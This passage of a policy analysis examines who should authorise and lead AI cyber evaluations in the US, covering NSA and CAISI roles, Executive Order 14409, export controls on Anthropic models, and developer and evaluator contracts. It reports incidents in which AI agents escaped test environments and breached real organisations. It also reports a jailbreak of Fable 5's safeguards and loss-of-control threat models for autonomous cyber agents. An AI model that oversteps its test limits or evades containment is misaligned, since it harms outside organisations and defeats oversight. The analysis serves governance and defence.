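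The published text does not mention AI, though it has a classified annex. It defines both kinds of operation by what they do to computers, whatever tools they use, so an AI agent's operation would seem to qualify. Just Security reads it the same way. The requirement for government control is more of an obstacle. A director can approve a plan in advance, but an agent may find a route that nobody planned, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Cooper and Chertoff warn that if an agent bypasses its limits, it would be acting outside government supervision, which could leave the company liable. They cite a recent Supreme Court decision, *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not order or authorise.

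An AI developer might be tempted to join the programme for rare data on how its model performs against real criminals. Because companies can propose operations themselves, a director should ask whether a proposal responds to a serious crime or to the developer's research needs. The financial penalty would do little to discourage abuse by a large firm, since the memorandum allows the departments to require a bond of at least $1 million, which is small for a frontier AI company.

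Few firms may want to join at first. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, thinks executives at companies able to work at scale are unlikely to accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks (Bailey, 2026, *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*). The operating procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, DiMolfetta reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*).

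The FBI can also act without such a programme. According to Mondaq's *Declassified*, the bureau's September 2026 strategy describes tools for remote surveillance and disruption that FBI agents use with a court's permission, and it allows for AI agents "subject to human review and legal controls". Court approval has an advantage over internal approval because a judge is outside the agency and has no stake in the model's success, although the judge may need technical help to understand what an AI agent could do beyond the warrant.

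### The case for using these bodies

The best argument for letting military and intelligence agencies test models against real targets is that only they can lawfully reach certain targets, such as an adversary's air-defence network. They also know more about such targets, because they may have watched a network for years and know which machines run a hospital and which belong to a military unit.

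Military and intelligence operators have experience that AI evaluators usually lack. They plan for the possibility of being discovered, estimate collateral effects, and coordinate with other agencies so that two American operations do not interfere with each other in the same network. An evaluation team that works mostly with simulations has had little need to do any of this.

Secrecy also helps, because the adversary would learn what to repair from a public account of a successful attack, and other attackers would learn how to copy it. But it also removes some of the checks that worked in 2026, when Anthropic looked for its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. If a classified test harmed an innocent company, the company might never learn who had entered its network, and other evaluators couldn't learn from the mistake.

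Another argument is that agencies will use these models whether or not anyone calls it testing. The first real operation with a new model is partly an experiment, and agencies should plan for that rather than pretend the model is a proven tool. This is a good reason to observe the model carefully during an operation that is already justified, after extensive work on closed ranges, but not to look for extra targets to practise on.

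### Escalation and collateral damage

The target cannot know that an intrusion is only a test. If a foreign military finds an American AI agent inside its command network, it will probably assume that an attack is coming. The worst case involves systems connected to nuclear weapons. An agent might enter an ordinary communications network that also carries nuclear warnings or orders, and the other government could have very little time to decide what the intrusion means.

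Testing against criminals carries less risk of war than testing against states, but it is often unclear whether a gang is separate from a government. The law firm Steptoe warns that operations against foreign criminals could escalate the cyber campaigns that hostile states run with them. The August memorandum's assumption that gangs are independent makes such escalation more likely, because a lack of evidence linking a gang to a state counts in favour of approval.

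Damage can also spread well beyond the target. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in losses. Unlike NotPetya, a capable agent might recognise a hospital and turn back, but a military operator would not want to rely on that ability. Several models in the 2026 incidents wrongly concluded that real companies were part of an exercise.

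### Loss of control

In May 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, published a report on what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. Just Security describes these as systems that could run cyber operations on their own at the level of sophisticated criminal groups, and possibly of intelligence agencies. They would work for weeks or months against well-defended networks and obtain their own computing power and money. The institute's researchers extended recent trends and gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such agents become feasible. One of those trends was AISI's older estimate of how fast cyber ability doubles. AISI's later estimate is faster, so using it would bring the date forward.

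The researchers identify several ways operators could lose control. The model may pursue its task in ways they did not intend, an adversary may sabotage it or turn it against them, or a fault may spread through a group of cooperating agents. Milder versions of unintended behaviour and spreading faults already occurred in the Hugging Face attack. An agent in setting E would be harder to recover because it would run partly on a hostile network, where its operators cannot just switch off the machines.

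An agency that tests an agent on real targets in secret would have to give up some supervision to stay better hidden. Every message between the agent and its operators gives the target a chance to trace who sent it. Operators who want to stay hidden therefore have a reason to contact the agent rarely and let it make more decisions alone, whereas a cautious evaluator would do the opposite.

The institute's researchers want executive-level approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations. Just Security proposes further safeguards for the August programme, including tests on realistic ranges before deployment and a way for operators to shut the system down. Requiring senior approval would slow some operations, and NSPM-13 was meant to avoid such delays. But the delay seems reasonable while agents are this unpredictable, and an operation too urgent for senior review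 is a bad time to try a new model.

### Other countries' sovereignty

American authorisation can make an operation legal only under American law. The country where a target's servers are located may treat the operation as a crime or a breach of its sovereignty, and Cooper and Chertoff note that the August memorandum does not address foreign law. Criminals often rent servers in countries unconnected to their crimes. An AI agent targeting a Russian-speaking gang could end up operating in a Dutch data centre that also holds the records of Dutch businesses.

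Governments accept that international law restricts the use of force and coercive interference in another state's affairs, but they disagree about whether it also restricts less serious cyberattacks. France holds that such an attack by a state can violate French sovereignty, while Britain has said that it sees no separate rule of this kind. In his 2020 speech, Ney said that state practice was not consistent enough to conclude that customary international law generally forbids such operations on another state's territory.

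Even on the American view, a lawful operation can anger an ally. A government can more easily explain a secret intrusion meant to stop an attack on a hospital than one meant to compare two AI models. The State Department would have to give that explanation, so it has good reason to want a say before the test begins.

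## Should the NSA or a civilian agency lead the United States government's tests?

Government agencies also test models they do not plan to use against anyone, to learn how dangerous a product will be once customers have it. In the United States, either the NSA or CAISI, the Commerce Department's small civilian testing centre, could lead this work. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA Director the power to decide which models need extra scrutiny, although CAISI already had agreements with developers to test their models.

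### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed the order on 2 June. In May, hours before the planned ceremony, he had rejected an earlier version that would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The final version allows up to 30 days.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary scheme for developers: the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the homeland security secretary (acting through CISA's director). The three had to consult several White House advisers and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

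The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber abilities. The officials also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA Director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials. This wording could refer to setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes it as the power to decide which models qualify. Either way, the NSA Director controls the label. NIST has a right to be heard on the benchmark's design but not on the determination.

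Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The developer can also help choose these partners, which may receive the model some time before the public does.

| Body | Role under section 3 |
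|---|---|
| NSA | Helps lead the benchmark and the voluntary scheme; its Director makes the determination |
| Treasury | Helps lead both |
| CISA | Helps lead both, and advises on the determination |
| NIST, CAISI's parent | Advises on both |
| National Cyber Director and science adviser | Advise on both, and on the determination |
| Developers | May ask for a determination, offer access and help choose partners |

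The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. But a developer that stays out of the scheme can still receive the label, because the NSA could test a model that is already on sale. Breaking Defense quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute as saying, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The developer might not learn the result, since the order requires the agencies to share assessments only "as appropriate".

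### Does any public text let someone approve a live test?

Section 3 gives officials power to assess models, but it does not let the NSA Director, or anyone else, approve a test on a working network or overrule an owner who refuses one. It also does not require approval for risky tests. A developer could learn that its model is covered and send it to an outside evaluator the next day with the filters off, and the order would not restrict this.

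Section 2 comes closest to granting permission. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. One of its jobs is to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning for vulnerabilities, which means keeping teams from duplicating or disrupting each other's work. But companies join voluntarily, so an operator can still refuse scans of its network.

Trump issued a companion directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it directs national security agencies to make the best models broadly available to their staff and to work with industry on security, which could include joint testing. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical experts in government, adds that the NSA's AI Security Center could run joint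 red-team exercises (simulated attacks) with willing companies. Neither source describes a general power to approve live tests on outsiders.

The voluntary scheme might cover live tests, but the White House has not published it. As far as the public record shows, accessing a real system still requires either the owner's permission or the separate legal powers that agencies have over foreign targets.

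The government owns many networks, and the NSA and CISA could legitimately help approve live tests on them. The defence department can agree to let a model attack its own systems. It may already have done so, since Defense One cites *New York Times* reporting that the NSA has used Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks.

The order's date helps explain why it does not address live tests. Its drafters were worried about what customers and criminals might do with a released model, and the public learned only in July that tests themselves had reached outside companies.

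### From CAISI's agreements to the August framework

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, adding to its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, the group on AI and national security that CAISI chairs.

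CAISI's position weakened soon afterwards. That month, the *Washington Post* reported that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In June, the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

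The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that an official would not say which metrics would apply or how the government would disclose results. Most of what the public knows comes from people whom officials briefed on 4 August. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model must be closed-source and state of the art and must pose national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, which may dilute the NSA's lead.

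Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing them then is reasonable for judging what customers will get, but it would do little about dangerous tests inside a company. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used, and it might never have reached this review.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This is an odd omission for a cyber programme, because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. The administration also has a commercial reason to be lenient with these models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants American open models used worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

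The exclusion matters less for Chinese models than for American open models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said a scheme built on cooperation was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models. The government can download a Chinese open model and test it, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 after its release in June. With American open models, the government loses the weeks before release, which are the last chance to fix anything.

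The NSA wants more access to models than the framework offers. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One. He did not say whether he meant ordinary commercial access, copies on government computers or early versions for testing, or whether any company had yet supplied an unreleased model. The agency has since planned a reorganisation with a new AI centre, due to begin in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*).

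In the autumn CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Executive Order 14434 had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The change leaves the underlying rules as they were, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. CAISSI's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security and to coordinate with the defence department and the intelligence agencies, so the classified benchmark is left to others.

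### The June export controls

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department separately required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

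The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cyber tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same tasks and that defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported this view in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export controls had been "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

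The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 went only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next developer knows little about what would trigger such an order or how to get it lifted.

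The legal basis is open to question. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear. A Harvard Law Review essay is more doubtful. Export rules can cover controlled information that a foreigner obtains, but the Commerce Department's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify the controlled information they would produce.

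This episode is the best available evidence on how much the choice of lead tester matters, and it suggests that the choice has mattered little so far. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that its director received a briefing on what the model could do, but that the centre's tests had little influence. The White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and outside advisers such as David Sacks apparently had more. The NSA was not in control either, since parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

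### Is the voluntary scheme really a licence?

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, and makes the case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The order promised in early June that there would be no licence. The action against Anthropic followed. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. Conner argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat a government request as optional.

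OpenAI agreed reluctantly, saying it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Critics on the right use language similar to Conner's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* calls it an ad hoc one.

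Conner is right that developers are under pressure. Two leading developers changed their plans within a month, and neither had a practical way to refuse. There is less evidence of a settled system, because both cases came before the White House had finished the framework and there is no public example of the government punishing a company for staying out of it. A formal licensing scheme would also include published criteria and a route of appeal, so developers are in some respects worse off without one. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory scheme without a statute, and the order cites none. That may explain why the administration has relied on requests, backed by the threat of other powers.

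Whether the government can delay a release affects which agency should lead the tests. A developer could ignore a biased or mistaken assessment if it were only advice, so the assessor's independence and the quality of its tests matter much more if the assessment can delay a product worth billions of dollars.

### What the NSA would bring

The NSA has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent, as Horizon notes, and model testing needs people who can tell a working exploit from one that only looks plausible. NSA staff have also broken into well-defended networks, which few AI researchers have done.

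The NSA also knows things that civilian testers do not. Suppose a model finds a new way into a common type of router. A civilian evaluator can confirm that the attack works, but the NSA may know that a hostile state has used the same method for years, in which case the model adds less danger than it first appears to. Or the NSA may know that several governments have tried and failed to break into that router. A benchmark that draws on this knowledge could measure how much a model would help a real attacker, which public benchmarks do poorly.

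The NSA's secure facilities are another advantage, because an unreleased model is worth stealing and the agency is used to guarding secrets. The government also keeps its most sensitive networks apart from the public internet, so a test there is less likely to go wrong as several private tests did in 2026. But an agent that escaped from its sandbox into a classified network could do more damage than one that reached an ordinary company. The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems would attract attackers.

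Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking. This is hard to dispute, since the NSA has to defend military networks against the attacks such models make possible. But the NSA could have early access without leading the tests. Himes also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

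### An agency that uses what it judges

A model that is good at hacking endangers the public but is useful to the NSA. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has been evaluating how well Mythos can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA Director, who decides which models are dangerous, also leads Cyber Command, which might want to use them.

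This could distort the NSA's judgement in more than one way. A low threshold would bring more models into the scheme and give the agency early access to them. A finding about a technique might also be more useful to its operators if nobody else heard of it. If the benchmark showed that a model could quietly take over a popular brand of firewall, a civilian tester would want the developer to block that behaviour and the manufacturer to fix the flaw, but an NSA operator with a target behind such a firewall might prefer both to wait. There is no public evidence that this has happened in a model test, but with a classified benchmark outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

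The order says that the government's access to a model should be subject to "use" requirements, so the framework may bar the NSA from taking a model it received for assessment and using it in operations. If it does, publishing that rule would reassure developers without revealing anything about the tests. Kosiba has promised that people will "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI follows the law, but keeping a useful finding quiet could be legal.

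The NSA's parent department, the Pentagon, has another conflict of interest. In March it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not relax limits on some military uses of its models, and the two sides have been in court since. The NSA now decides whether Anthropic's products count as dangerous. The Director may be fair, but outsiders cannot check a decision that rests on a secret test.

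### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The government already has a procedure for a similar conflict, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency discovers a software flaw that the manufacturer does not know about, officials use this process to decide whether to report the flaw to make everyone safer or keep it for spying and military operations. The first Trump administration published the rules in a charter in November 2017.

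An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which tells the other members within one business day. The members include the Treasury and the departments of State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the military and intelligence agencies. Those with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree with or object to the submitting agency's recommendation. They weigh how widely people use the affected product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how valuable it is for intelligence, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. If they disagree, a review board decides, and a member that objects can appeal. The board reviews each year any flaw it has decided to keep secret.

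This gives civilian departments a voice in decisions that the NSA might otherwise make alone, but the NSA runs the secretariat. The charter allows exceptions, for example where an agreement with a foreign partner or a contractor forbids disclosure, and it doesn't cover misconfigurations, which attackers often rely on. Outsiders see little of the results. An unclassified intelligence report gives the number of flaws the government disclosed in 2023 (39) but not the number it kept secret.

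A wrong decision about whether to disclose a flaw can cause serious harm. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. Many organisations had not yet installed the patch, and attackers used EternalBlue in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

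The process would cover only part of the conflict over AI models. If the NSA finds a new flaw while testing a model, the flaw should go to the board like any other. But the board was designed for flaws that people find slowly, and Breaking Defense reports that Mythos can discover thousands in widely used software. The board gives its members five days to respond to each flaw, so it would fall behind. The new clearinghouse could handle some of the flaws, but the order doesn't specify how the two would work together.

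The board also has no role in deciding what the government says about the model itself. A manufacturer can patch a flaw it knows about, but no patch removes a model's general skill at finding flaws, so the useful response might be to warn defenders or delay the release. An equivalent process for models would let Commerce, CISA and the State Department see an NSA finding and argue for disclosing it. Its secretariat should probably be outside the NSA.

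### Secrecy and foreign customers

Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret is sensible, because a developer that saw them could train its model on them, and an adversary could learn which attacks the NSA worries about. But neither reason explains why the whole framework is secret. The White House chose not to publish even the framework's rules, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They were still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, has sued for the documents and the legal authority behind them (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

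A commentary in Semafor offers a less sinister explanation. It says that regulators do not approve drugs or cars with secret tests, but that the government is probably not hiding much, because the science of testing these models barely exists. If so, publishing the methods would be useful for a different reason, because outside researchers could help improve them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

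Foreign buyers and governments also have reasons to worry. A German hospital that buys an American model might wonder whether the NSA found a weakness in it during those 30 days and kept the weakness secret. Ropes & Gray expects non-American developers to be wary of sending their models to an American signals-intelligence agency for classified evaluation, which could divide the American and foreign AI industries. Allies do not know whether they qualify as trusted partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use these models as moving from open politics into national security.

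A civilian lead would reduce this distrust but not remove it. The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, issued the June order against foreign users. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) blames the administration's volatility, which would affect any agency the administration directs.

### OpenAI's case for a civilian lead

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the day after Trump signed the order, calls for strengthening CAISI as the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said CAISI already had the "sophisticated testing" the job needed and a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also thought the classified benchmark could cause confusion about how much the NSA would scrutinise models, according to SiliconANGLE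 (2026).

The full text would still involve the NSA, since it would require national security agencies to lend CAISI staff and data. It would also give CAISI access to classified computers and have CAISI's director report to a cabinet-level official. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. But its job would be "to conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

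In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan's (2026) most serious objection is to the plan's deadline. If CAISI failed to finish an evaluation in time, even for lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead. She also points out that CAISI would develop some of its methods with the companies it evaluates, so it might give official approval to the industry's own standards.

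OpenAI would benefit from a friendly evaluator without a veto, but that does not make its argument wrong. Not all developers want the weakest available supervisor. Anthropic's plan, which Khan also mentions, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails testing.

As Khan describes them, neither plan covers approval of the tests themselves. OpenAI's would let companies share models with outside evaluators before or during CAISI's review, because OpenAI did not want a "single institutional gatekeeper". In June that looked like a sensible way to get more expert opinions. Now that the incidents at Irregular have come to light, it would be reasonable to add that CAISI should at least see the containment plan.

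### Can the civilian agencies do the work?

CAISI has far fewer resources than its British counterpart, AISI. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Transformer puts AISI's budget at nearly six times CAISI's, mainly because it includes about $5 million a year that CAISI receives from a government loan. AISI also has more than three times the staff. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their summer models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. This comparison may be a little unfair, since CAISI could have reported problems privately, but it is consistent with the difference in resources.

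CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring it more influence and funding, but others fear the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry. The new Super Intelligence Force may add to the confusion. The director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's technology chief lead it, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of the same report.

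A civilian agency can also have a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, and CAISI's mandate includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI could be tempted to test a popular American product too leniently, just as the NSA could be tempted to keep a useful finding to itself. But outsiders can check an unclassified test if CAISI publishes it, so the order to stop publishing removed much of the reason for preferring a civilian tester.

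Even so, the centre has a strong technical team, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Congress could fund more staff. One bill would raise the budget to $20 million and write the centre's duties into law, and another draft would authorise $100 million. Khan expects salaries for scarce experts and secure computing to take most of that, because running tests costs much less than training a model.

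CISA is a possible alternative, but it would be better placed to advise on the risk to infrastructure than to run a testing programme. It already works with the owners of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, which would help if an owner wanted to volunteer for a live test. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director, according to Horizon. It also has urgent work protecting federal networks from these same models.

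### The national laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories could take on some of the classified work. They have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, as Horizon notes. The three nuclear weapons laboratories also have secure buildings and staff with clearances. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested in 2025 that the department could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. Under NSPM-11, the department must help create an AI "test range" for national security.

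The laboratories have experience with real equipment too. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used a cyberattack to wreck a large diesel generator, showing that hackers could physically destroy power equipment. They did this on the laboratory's own site, so no customer lost electricity. An evaluation could have a frontier model attack industrial machinery under similar conditions.

Moving the tests to the Energy Department's laboratories would partly separate judging a model from using it, because the laboratories do not run the NSA's spying operations but do work for other agencies, including defence and intelligence ones. Their results could be just as secret as the NSA's, and a foreign customer might not find a nuclear weapons laboratory more reassuring. Executive Order 14409 gives the Energy Department no role, so the President would have to assign one.

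### Splitting the work

The agencies already cooperate. The NSA's AI Security Center, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, has worked with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon. In October it joined CAISSI and CISA in publishing the guidance on preparing for AI incidents (NSA (2026)). Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wants more cooperation. He praised the NSA's expertise and asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

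A sensible division would have CAISSI deal with developers, run repeatable tests on closed ranges and publish the results. The NSA would write tasks based on classified knowledge, and cleared staff from both agencies would run them in a secure facility. A civilian official would then decide whether the model was covered, after hearing from the NSA. The developer would receive reasons for the decision, with the secret details removed. The NSA could still ask the developer for a copy of the model to use in operations, under a separate agreement.

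The main practical difficulty is getting classified information to the civilian agency. Khan notes that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form, and 30 days is a short time to coordinate two agencies. A civilian official might also defer to the NSA whenever it cited evidence that the official could not properly test. Training a few CAISSI staff to examine classified results would help more than giving the official a formal veto.

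The lead agency could also reduce the number of unsafe tests without any new power over other people's networks. It could refuse to take part in a test, or to accept its results, unless the developer had isolated the environment and assigned someone who could stop the model. Developers that want a quick and favourable review would have a strong reason to comply. CAISI could publish these conditions for everyone to follow, while the NSA might classify them.

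If the NSA considered a model dangerous on classified evidence and CAISI's tests showed nothing unusual, the White House would probably have to settle the dispute. Trump's advisers settled the Anthropic case themselves in June, and they could do the same with the next case unless Congress writes the agencies' roles into law.

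## Can developers and private evaluators approve their own tests?

Developers and private evaluators mostly approve their own tests already. Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to ask anyone before starting a risky cyber test, and the federal guidance of October 2026 is voluntary. If the targets are the developer's own machines, nobody outside the company has to agree. The 2026 incidents made this arrangement harder to defend, but requiring a government licence for every test would also have serious problems.

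### What the safety frameworks decide

Developers' safety frameworks mainly cover what a company should do after it finds that a model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum set out its members' cyber thresholds in February 2026. Anthropic's threshold is a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Google DeepMind's is a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. One of Meta's is a model that can break into a well-protected company network from start to finish without help. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer may add safeguards or limit the model's development and release.

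A developer usually learns whether a model has reached a threshold by running a cyber evaluation, so the threshold is a poor guide to how carefully to run the first one. A cautious company can assume the model has reached the threshold until it knows more, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

The frameworks also assign responsibility for decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the main decisions to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had corporate governance bodies review the company's response when a model reached a warning level.

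These provisions concern results, safeguards and release. Permission to start an evaluation is a smaller and more frequent decision, and the team that wants the data can easily end up making it. It was only after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI planned to clarify who may pause or restart such work.

Some frameworks do cover dangers inside the company. The Forum notes that some distinguish deliberate misuse from unintentional hazards that emerge from a model's cyber abilities. An agent that escapes from a test would be an unintentional hazard. Developers could extend their frameworks to tests without inventing much, because the Forum already advises them to write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses it exploits, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. A test plan could use the same form, with the model under test as the attacker and the tester's own network as its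 first target.

### How contracts divide the work

When a private firm runs the test, two companies share the job of containing the model, and each may assume the other has done it. All four of Anthropic's serious cases happened in test environments built by the same outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*), and that partner was Irregular.

Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to repair a system, since each company then checks everything. But it doesn't settle whether Anthropic or Irregular was responsible under their agreement, or what Irregular had promised its other clients.

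A clause requiring an isolated environment would probably not have prevented the Anthropic cases, because both companies believed they had one. A better contract would require evidence of isolation. For example, the evaluator could show before each run that a connection attempt from inside the test machine fails, and the developer could withhold the model until it saw the result. The contract should also settle who watches the run, who can end it, and which company notifies the owner if the model enters an outsider's systems. If the contract doesn't say who gives that notice, each company's lawyers may wait for the other company to do it.

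When the model runs on their own servers, developers can back up these terms by refusing to answer the evaluator's requests. Anthropic has automated part of this. Its new classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

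A contract can also move the cost of an accident from one company to the other, but it cannot reduce what either owes the victim, because the victim has not signed it.

### Who may use a model with lowered safeguards?

The developer also decides this, because it controls the filters and can grant or withdraw access. After its incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks. It announced on 31 August that the tests had resumed.

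RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers and evaluators adopt common terms for levels of access. Black-box access lets a tester see only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box access lets the tester examine its internal workings, and grey-box access is in between. The paper also recommends giving evaluators only the access their work needs, and only for a limited time.

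Switching off the filters is separate from these levels. A cyber evaluator may need a model that does not refuse, but rarely needs a copy of the model. It could use an unfiltered version on the developer's servers, with access that expires when the test ends. The developer would keep the model and still be able to stop it.

Evaluators are also targets for attackers. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, disclosed that thieves had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year and that attackers had later probed its public infrastructure. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Theft of a key to an unfiltered research model could do much more damage, so a developer can reasonably examine an evaluator's security before giving it such a key.

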